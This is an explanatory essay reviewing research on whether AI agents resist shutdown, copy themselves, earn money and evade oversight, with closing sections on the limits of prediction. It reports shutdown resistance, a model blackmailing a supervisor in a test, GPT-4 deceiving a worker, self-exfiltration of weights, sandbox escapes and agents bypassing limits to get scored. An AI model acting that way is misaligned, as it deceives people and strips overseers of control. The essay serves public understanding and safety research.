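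Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) had already given part of an answer by dropping the assumption of perfect behaviour. It covers a wide range of agents that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting, including any whose choices depend only on the expected value of the outcomes. A clumsy agent at the fork will still turn right for most settings if it can aim at any of the four rooms equally well. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that trained agents will tend to seek power insofar as they optimize the reward they were trained on. His later doubts are about how far trained agents do optimize that reward.

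Turner hasn't decided that AI is safe. In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, written under his online name, TurnTrout, he suggests that trained agents might come to want power for its own sake as well as for its uses. An agent that found extra access helpful in thousands of training tasks might seek it in a task where it didn't help. If so, we could still predict power-seeking where the theorem doesn't apply, but the prediction would be about habits the agent learned in training.

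### Do current models resist shutdown?

An agent can have a reason to keep running and still stop when someone asks. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the expected outcome of staying on will reliably stop people from pressing its off button, while one that prefers the expected outcome of being shut down will press the button itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, responds with the example of his dog, which likes eating disgusting things off the ground but drops them when told to. The dog's preferences depend on whether someone has told it to stop, and experiments can show whether a model's preferences depend on requests in the same way.

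In the best-known test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered more problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

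Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the task 1,000 times under each set of conditions.

| Conditions | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| An instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown has priority, and how to comply | 100% |
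| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after Gemini finishes its task | 100% |

The 7% overstates Gemini's resistance, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if Gemini only saved its answers first. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also stopped resisting under the clearer instructions. The researchers concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the test gave little evidence of a wish to survive. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance instructions and failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

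A commenter on Google DeepMind's post replied that this was still instrumental convergence, because the models avoided shutdown so they could finish their maths, and Bostrom's argument doesn't require a wish to survive. Another commenter distinguished this narrow reasoning about one task from a general tendency to stay on that training might instil, and saw no evidence of the general tendency. The two seem to agree about what happened. Reasoning about one task is enough for Bostrom's prediction, but a model that stops avoiding shutdown when someone states the priorities clearly isn't much of a threat.

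Thorstad adds that no serious harm was at stake, that this was a single task, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to generalize to catastrophes. But clear instructions help only with an agent that still follows them, and overseers have to think of each instruction in advance. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 shutdowns.

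In a test of Anthropic's Claude 4, the model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Confusion about a list of maths problems can't explain this, though the emails gave the model the material for blackmail. All these tests concern continued operation. Separate tests measure whether models can obtain money and computers.

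### Aims without a method or a date

Bostrom concludes that we can predict these aims but not the particular actions an AI will take to pursue them. The AIs in three published scenarios all seek computing power, as his thesis predicts, but by different means. Clippy steals, Karnofsky's AIs can earn money, and Agent-4 stays at its company.

The thesis also can't be used to predict when an agent will act. An agent may wait because acquiring resources now would do its goal more harm than good. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with people as long as cooperation produces more digits, and turns on them as soon as it expects more digits without them. Although its good behaviour until then would be real, people could learn almost nothing from it about what the AI would do next.

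The thesis also doesn't specify which target an agent would choose. An agent that needs computing power could look for it at a cloud company, a university or its own developer. Overseers can still list things to guard, such as model weights, payment accounts and the means of switching an agent off. But an honest agent with a big job also needs more memory and time, so a request for them is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

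## Money, computing power and copies: what has been claimed and measured

An AI agent normally runs on computers that belong to its developer or to a customer, who can switch it off or stop paying. To keep running without them, a rogue AI would need a copy of its weights, hardware that can run them, income to pay for that hardware, and a way to survive attempts to shut it down. Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether models can copy themselves, but they know much less about whether an agent could support itself afterwards.

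*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a public model with 122 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They take up about 119 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop's drive, but running the model requires two H100s, powerful datacenter chips that together rent for $5–8 an hour. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only one A100, an older chip that rents for $1–2 an hour, so running one copy continuously for a year would cost about $9,000 to $18,000.

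The weights of a closed model are harder to get than those of a public one, which anyone can download. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to their closed models' weights. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known rule of this kind.

### A chain of conditions

An AI system replicates autonomously when it sets up running copies of itself and sustains them without human help. In November 2024, METR published a threat model (a description of how a particular danger could arise) for what it calls rogue replication. METR defines this as the ability to evade shutdown and to acquire and maintain the resources that AI systems need to operate independently of people.

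In the threat model, an AI model first has to get out of its developer's control through theft, a public release or its own efforts. The agents then have to obtain money and computing power, use them to run more copies, and keep those copies going while the authorities look for them. METR saw no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, and thought that competent ones could probably hide most of their computers.

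An agent that failed at any of these four stages would get no further. If it had an even chance at each, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four one time in sixteen. But the stages aren't independent, because an agent good enough to earn money in secret is probably good at hiding too.

In late 2025, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR thought it very unlikely that agents would be capable of rogue replication within six months. The model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about two hours and 40 minutes. On METR's most pessimistic projection, that task length would reach about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which METR still considered too low for a catastrophe. METR noted that agents do worse in messy situations than in tests. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending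 machine or organizing a party. A rogue AI would face harder conditions, since fraud investigators and the police would be trying to catch it.

The argument about task length weakened quickly. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours was reporting that the best models could do almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. The argument about messy situations has held up better so far.

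AI companies have made autonomous replication less of a priority. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026. OpenAI moved it from the group of abilities that can hold up a release to a research category.

### Testing the skills one at a time

In 2025 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published *RepliBench*, a detailed test of the separate skills. It covers four areas: obtaining model weights, getting the model running on other computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the computers for a long time. It has 65 tasks in 20 groups, although one caption gives the number of tasks as 86. The models worked in a sandbox, mostly with simulated versions of outside services such as banks and cloud companies.

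The test covered seven leading models. The best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on 9 of the 20 when only their hardest versions counted. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeded in only 7% of single attempts would meet it, and a rogue AI may not get ten attempts at persuading the same bank.

Models did well on tasks with clear rules, such as renting a server of the right size. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity checks banks make before opening an account, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights or to set up copies that would keep running. The institute expected models to do better on the identity checks soon, because better image generators had come out since the test.

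On 11 of the 20 groups, success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models were still best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and weakest at running copies and keeping them going.

RepliBench is better at ruling replication out than at confirming it. A model that can't do one of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do every task separately might still fail to do them in a row.

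### Copies that make copies

Other experiments test the steps in sequence. In one from 2025, a public model copied itself to another machine in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to that machine. Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade, made their agents break into the other machine first. They counted a run as a success if it left a working copy of a model on that machine.

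| Model controlling the agent | Success when the agent didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 33% | 27% |

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and Opus 4.6. The figures without refusals are more relevant to a rogue AI, which would presumably be willing to copy itself. Refusals are also weak protection in public models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

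The copies could make more copies. The researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter model a single instruction on a machine in Canada. In less than three hours, and with no further human help, it spread through the United States and Finland to India, where the researchers stopped it.

Air and colleagues had made this much easier than it would be on the real internet. They built the target machines to be easy to break into and left out the defences that a company would normally have. They also told the agents where to find each target and made sure it had chips that could run the model. Few computers on the internet have such chips, and the researchers think finding ones that an agent could also break into would probably be the main obstacle.

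For a population of copies to grow, each copy has to produce more than one other, on average, before somebody removes it. The 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9% of its attempts at the second step of a chain and 6% at the third. The targets were different, so this doesn't prove that later copies were worse. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts, on average, to produce a new one. It might have time for them, since setting up a copy took 30 to 60 minutes and the typical company takes 10 days to notice an intruder. But it would also need about 17 suitable targets, and nobody reacting to the failed attempts.

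*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found that persistence can make up for a lack of skill. The researchers released a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next on its own, into an isolated network. It was controlled by a model small enough to run on a single chip. Individual copies often failed, but others kept trying the difficult machines until one got in. Like the agents in hide-and-seek, the copies could fail without serious consequences, which an agent on the real internet often can't do.

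The experiments with Claude and GPT also count as "self-replication" only in a loose sense, because those agents had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen instead. A rogue AI in the same position could run a public model and give it instructions, but that model would be a helper rather than a copy. The helper might be less capable, and it might not share the AI's goal. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has to solve the second problem before it can trust its successor.

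Experts have not reached a consensus. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". It finds that two studies from 2025, the one with the 70% success rate and RepliBench, support opposite conclusions. Neither shows an AI sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles. The Palisade experiments combine more of the steps, but their agents didn't have to earn anything or hide from anyone.

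There is less evidence that models would try to replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a study in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under pressure. In another study, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, it did so in 0.5% of trials. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own tests by the end of 2025.

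### Earning a living

Models have done much worse in tests of earning money than in tests of copying themselves. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four tries. In another experiment, the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale. It also mismanaged the schedule so badly that the shop had to close for three days.

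*OpenLife* (2026) followed agents that ran for months. One of them, sami, collected its essays into a short book and put it on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any of the agents had earned outside the tasks their researchers gave them. Five dollars would rent a single A100 GPU for between two and a half and five hours.

Four days is not long to start a business, and an agent that runs a shop badly might do better at freelance programming. These tests also don't measure how much an agent could get by stealing, which Clippy does. Still, an AI that has to pay for its own hardware can't cover that cost with occasional sales, and theft attracts investigators.

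Spending money seems to need much less intelligence than earning it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software for a network that delivers files to users. Each node inherits its economic settings from the node that created it and acquires servers for new nodes through a commercial market. The researchers ran the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace to prepare for full-scale use. A program like this can handle the purchases, but it still needs customers for what it sells.

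### Human helpers

A person could fill several of these gaps. The AIs Karnofsky describes get human allies to buy property and rent servers for them, and the RepliBench results suggest this would help. The institute concluded that models would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system "without human enablers", because a person can pass an identity check that a model can't.

The best-known example of an AI using a human helper comes from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. When the model needed to get past a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment,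 and the worker solved the puzzle.

The testers helped GPT-4 along, although people often retell this as a story about an AI that hired someone on its own initiative. They concluded that GPT-4 was not capable of autonomous replication. The worker's part is more instructive because the small, ordinary job gave no hint of a larger plan, and the worker accepted a plausible excuse despite being suspicious.

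More recent agents have deceived people with less help. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) reports that agents escaped their sandbox during security tests at the AI Security Institute and invented human identities to trick people. Moody thinks "rogue" is the wrong word for these incidents because it treats software too much like a person, but the choice of word doesn't change the effect on the people deceived.

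### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

A rogue AI could avoid most of these problems by staying where it is. In a rogue deployment, like U3's in Clymer's story, the company unknowingly pays the bills, and the agents don't need to copy their weights elsewhere.

For METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours makes the stronger claim that models at all four companies now have the means, the motive and the opportunity. METR's "plausibly" is better supported, since METR did not catch any agent running a rogue deployment.

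METR suggests that an agent might seek more computing power to complete its tasks, rather than to rule the world. Agents often have a limited budget of computing power, and their training rewards them for finishing hard tasks, or appearing to. More computing power helps with both, as instrumental convergence would predict. In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, a task required Claude Opus 4.6 to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through a password-protected account that had run out of credit. The agent noted that only its results would be scored, so it looked online for a free model and used that instead. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

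As for means, agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, if their progress was easy to check. Their permissions gave them the opportunity. Agents at AI companies often have the same access as the employee they work for, so they could take about as much computing power as that employee could.

METR did not think such a deployment would last, because the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They would have had to get a long series of decisions right and keep the records of their activity and spending consistent. If investigators have a 10% chance of noticing a deployment each day, it has about a 4% chance of going unnoticed for a month.

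David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious AI. He estimated that a model trying to achieve anything significant there would be caught within days, or weeks at most. He also wrote 16 plans that would work against the company's monitoring and 16 that wouldn't. Anthropic's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart, although recognizing a good plan should be easier than inventing one.

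This is reassuring only while agents remain poor strategists, and the companies are working hard to improve them. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible" within months. The finding also holds only if the company investigates. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee has the evidence it needs to stop Agent-4 but keeps it running.

### Where could the largest models run?

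In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press asked researchers whether this was realistic, and *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes two who disagree.

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies. He imagines an AI that arranges to run on a cloud company's hardware, where its developer can no longer switch it off. The cloud company has no reason to switch it off, because the AI pays its bills or someone else does without knowing the AI is there. The AI could then spread by hacking more machines or finding money.

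John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls this "completely unrealistic" for the smartest current models because they need massive datacenters to run. He says very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He would worry more if there were evidence that such a model could replicate on other systems.

Companies don't publish the size of their largest models, so outsiders can only roughly check Thickstun's claim. The 122-billion-parameter model takes up about one gigabyte per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would fill about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 13 chips, or perhaps 16 to leave enough memory to run it. Sixteen chips make up two standard servers, which would rent for roughly $40 to $64 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. A model ten times larger would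 need about 160 chips, which is a lot of equipment but still a small part of a large datacenter.

Training leading AI models and serving them to millions of customers at once takes massive datacenters, but running a single copy takes far less computing power. Karnofsky calculates that the computers used to train a model can run an enormous number of copies of it. 80,000 Hours suggests that a small cloud setup of the kind an employee's agent could start would be enough to run about one copy of a leading model.

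So Thickstun is right that a leading model couldn't run on just any computer, and most machines it might break into would be useless. His claim that it would have almost nowhere to go is weaker, since cloud companies rent out suitable servers every day. Aguirre's account is weak on how the AI would pay for servers. Two of them at those prices would cost between $350,000 and $560,000 a year, and Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four days. The AI would first need to get its own weights out, past the two people who have to approve the transfer.

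A less capable model could run on less computing power. The AI Security Institute found that the public models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Even if the most capable models are too big to escape, public models that match their hacking skills may be available within about half a year. Those may still need datacenter chips, but smaller models are improving too.

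Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, they examine whether small models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

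Such a population would grow slowly, doubling every few days. At three days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month if nobody removed any. The population would be hard to shut down because the copies would be spread across thousands of homes.

Critics object that the experiments don't show self-replication. They say the tests were too simple and the model in control ran on other hardware, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The criticism of the tests is fair. The experiments show that cheap devices can run a small model, and that large models can replicate under easy conditions. Nobody has yet shown a small model spreading across cheap devices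 by itself, and the prediction that this will happen soon depends on a trend continuing.

A small model running in a television box would still be far less capable than Sable or Agent-5. The AI Security Institute says that autonomous replication could have consequences ranging from a minor annoyance, like a very persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. The systems that are easiest to host are also the least capable, so the hardware objection is a stronger argument against a hidden superintelligence than against a nuisance that nobody can get rid of.

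### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Once copies are running on many people's machines, it is unclear who could stop them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no single party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across different organizations' systems. A company may believe it has retired its agents while copies keep running elsewhere, and it is still responsible for what they do. Governments could step in, but they might not know at first what they were facing. *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise, run by the research organization RAND, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to work out who or what was behind the attack.

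In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary RAND study, Vermeer (2025) considers what a government could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and posed an immediate, catastrophic threat. Vermeer examines three extreme measures that one country could, in principle, take quickly and without anyone else's agreement: releasing a specialized AI to hunt the rogue one, shutting down the global internet, or exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to create an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics.

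None of the three is sure to work, and all could do great damage. A pulse strong enough to disable the AI's computers would also disable hospitals and power grids over a wide area. An AI built to hunt another across the internet would need to spread widely itself, and its makers would have to keep control of it. Shutting down the internet would separate the copies from one another and from their money, but it wouldn't switch off any already running, and it would cut off the people trying to find them.

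## What an AI can and cannot learn about the world from the internet

A rogue AI with money, hardware and copies would still need to plan, which means predicting how people, markets and machines will respond. An agent makes these predictions using its world model, its internal picture of its surroundings. Suppose an agent's payment for a rented server fails. It expects the company to send two warnings before cutting it off, so it spends the week looking for a cheaper server. If the company cuts off customers the same day, the agent loses its server because its world model was wrong, even if its reasoning was faultless.

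The AIs in the published scenarios have very good world models. Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, for example, knows what would worry the committee that oversees it. Bengio pointed out that AI systems can read the whole internet fairly quickly, which no person can do.

A model trained on text might learn how the world works, or only which words tend to follow which. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the numbers inside the model. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the model suggested moves that were legal in the new one. Two years later, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave good directions, but the street map they reconstructed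 from its answers included streets that don't exist, and the model did much worse when they forced it to take detours. Both models were small and trained on only one subject, so these results show what can happen rather than what usually does. The taxi result matters more for a rogue AI, because its overseers would be blocking its actions and forcing it to find alternatives.

Errors in a world model also do more harm when an agent uses it to plan. An agent that compares many plans picks the one that looks best, and a plan may look best only because the model is wrong about it. The search algorithm that piled all its carbon atoms on one point had found an error in the physicists' model. Some of the agents that recruited one another in 2026 likewise acted on a false belief about how they would be graded.

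### Ten years for each picture

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a careful mind could infer from very little data. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Scientists record the changes as a string of binary digits. The digits come in groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats every 512 groups, which suggests a grid, like a picture. The changes stop after a month and a half and about 4.2 million digits.

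After years of work, two main theories remain. The grid either shows objects in a five-dimensional space or is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. A second picture arrives ten years later, and its first 128 digits show that the objects have moved slightly and that the automaton theories are wrong. Physicists have to revise their laws of motion after the third picture. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as they expected.

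The pictures turn out to be frames of a video. The people live inside a computer simulation, and its makers are slow and not very bright. The people learn enough to trick their makers into giving them internet access, and then they take over. This takes half a billion years for the people but three days for the makers.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory might not be its leading hypothesis, but the AI would take it seriously.

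He accepts that there are limits. A binary digit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But twenty digits could narrow a million equally likely possibilities to one, and a single picture in the story has over four million digits. He argues that the limit is so high that people never get near it. Getting near it would take enormous computing power, though, and his ideal method, which checks every hypothesis a computer could express, would take an infinite amount.

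The story also gives its people far more time than a real AI would have. They get half a billion years in three days, so they think roughly 60 billion times faster than their makers. The fastest AI that Amodei describes works at about 100 times human speed, and would need five weeks to do ten years of thinking about one frame.

### Two apples

titotal, who is a computational physicist as well as a chess amateur, wrote a long reply about the apple. He agrees that a superintelligence could learn a surprising amount from a few frames, including that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple is speeding up. After that, each new frame adds less. Frame 2,001 of a falling apple shows almost nothing that the first 2,000 didn't.

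Newton's theory is that all masses attract one another. In a video of two apples falling side by side, this attraction would be too small to see, so the apples would seem to count against the theory by falling straight down and not toward each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds because of it. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because he forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose that an extremely heavy object was out of view, when it would be simpler to suppose that the camera was on an accelerating spaceship.

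Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed 160-kilogram balls, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal concludes that an AI could work out the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, but couldn't do it without those experiments. He also admits that he tricked his readers, because the apple and the grass in his illustrations were computer graphics, and neither theory of gravity applied to them.

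Yudkowsky's claim holds up in its weakest form, that an AI might well think of general relativity early on. Einstein himself reached the theory partly by thinking about accelerating rooms. But an AI can't rely on a theory in a plan if it has no way to tell whether that theory or one of a thousand others is correct. In the story, too, a whole civilization of geniuses thinks for years without being able to decide between two theories, until about two minutes of new data rule one out. The geniuses later learn a great deal from their makers' physics papers, which describe experiments the makers have done.

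### Knowledge that nobody has written down

An AI with internet access can look up the law of gravity and combine results that no single person has read together. It can't look up the result of an experiment that nobody has done. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay about the limits of prediction, imagined an AI trying to find out how often spinach causes some disease. Rereading every study and blog post might narrow its estimate from between 30% and 70% to between 56% and 68%, but it would need new measurements to do better. People can now design an mRNA vaccine in two days, as another commenter replied, but they needed decades of earlier experiments to get there, and testing, manufacture and approval may still take a year or more.

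An AI can do some kinds of research without a laboratory. It can test a program by running it, and AI systems now solve important open problems in mathematics, which requires no physical measurements. Research on AI itself mostly consists of training models and seeing how they perform, which takes a lot of computing power. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 can therefore build its successor without leaving the company's datacenters. An AI can also experiment on people online, as companies do when they show customers two versions of a page and compare sales, but it has to wait for people to respond.

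Most steps in the scenarios rely on things people have written about at length, such as renting servers, hiring strangers, running a business and advising politicians. An AI may still lack local knowledge, such as how a particular bank clerk reacts to an odd request, but it can learn that as it goes. The nanomachines in Yudkowsky's 2008 route and Gwern's story would probably need new experiments. The biological weapons in later stories would too, but by then the AIs in *AI 2027* have factories and willing workers, and years in which to use them. Experimenting would still delay these AIs and give clues to anyone watching.

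### Twelve bounces

Even unlimited experiments would not make everything predictable. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that nobody can forecast far ahead. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the example of the weather. Computer forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the local climate.

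In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a simpler case. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. A ball bounces between them without slowing down, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d when it reaches the first disk. The disk is curved, so the ball meets the surface at an angle that is off by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this, and the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, its path is off by at least

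new error = L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, and after N bounces it is at least 5ᴺ times as large. Quantum mechanics prevents the player from placing the ball much more precisely than to within the width of an atom, or 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Even with that precision, the error after 12 bounces would be at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of one might miss it.

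The same formula shows how little the player gains from greater precision.

| Error at the start | Bounce after which the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2nd |
| 0.1 millimetres | 4th |
| 0.001 millimetres | 7th |
| The width of an atom | 12th |

Improving the player's aim from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom makes it a million times more precise and gains eight bounces. A superintelligence might design better cameras and launchers than people can, but each further bounce would require five times more precision, until precision reached its physical limit.

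Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, but they describe this as an open question, since single neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. If they are right, even a superintelligence would find it hard to control a person precisely for long. An agent may not need to predict individuals, though. A charity that writes to 10,000 people can't predict who will give, but if one in a hundred usually does, it can expect roughly 100 donations. Heninger and Johnson accept that such statistics are often predictable in simple chaotic systems, but in more complicated ones the statistics can also change unpredictably.

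### Catching the ball

Good pinball players limit how long the ball bounces around by catching it with a flipper, aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it, and catching it again. Heninger mentions this as evidence that skilled players avoid chaos where they can, but several LessWrong commenters thought it undermined his conclusion. One quoted Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, which suggests that skill can be high even where prediction is tightly limited.

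Suppose a player in the three-disk example can nudge the ball back to within 0.1 millimetres of its intended path after every third bounce. The error grows to 12.5 millimetres before each correction, and the player can keep this up indefinitely. A player who launches the ball with atomic precision but can't touch it again will lose track of it by the 12th bounce. Frequent corrections can make up for poor foresight. A commenter gave the example of fusion reactors, whose control systems aren't very smart but react fast enough to hold a plasma that would otherwise disperse in milliseconds.

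An agent can also avoid the unpredictable parts of the world. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* expected a capable planner to choose plans that don't depend on predicting them. An agent that cares only about its pinball score may not play at all. One commenter listed nine ways to get a high score without being good at the game, including paying a professional and faking a photograph of the scoreboard.

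*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that people do make long-term plans, which they couldn't if chaos made such planning hopeless. An AI's advantage would depend on how much predictable structure people have left undiscovered, which nobody knows. Heninger and Johnson argue only that some tasks have a low ceiling on performance, and they expect that an AI could far outperform people at plenty of others.

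But an agent can correct its errors only if it can see how things are going and act before an error has grown too large. An AI that runs a business gets thousands of chances to do this. An AI like Bostrom's, which prepares in secret and then strikes, gets very few when it strikes, because it has never seen how people respond to such an attack. Somebody might also notice each correction. Chaos is therefore a better objection to a plot in which twenty things must happen in order than to an AI that gathers money and influence over several years.

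### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting tournaments are one way to test how well current models understand the real world. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It then scores the bots' forecasts against the professionals'. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

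100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the bots did as well as the professionals. If the bots thought something was 60% likely, the professionals thought it was 73% likely, and it happened, the bots would score about −20.

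| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is like the difference between forecasts of 60% and 60.2%, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. In the spring, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. But the best individual forecasters are still human. When Wilson ranked everyone separately for the summer, professionals took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more forecasters did not improve the forecasts.

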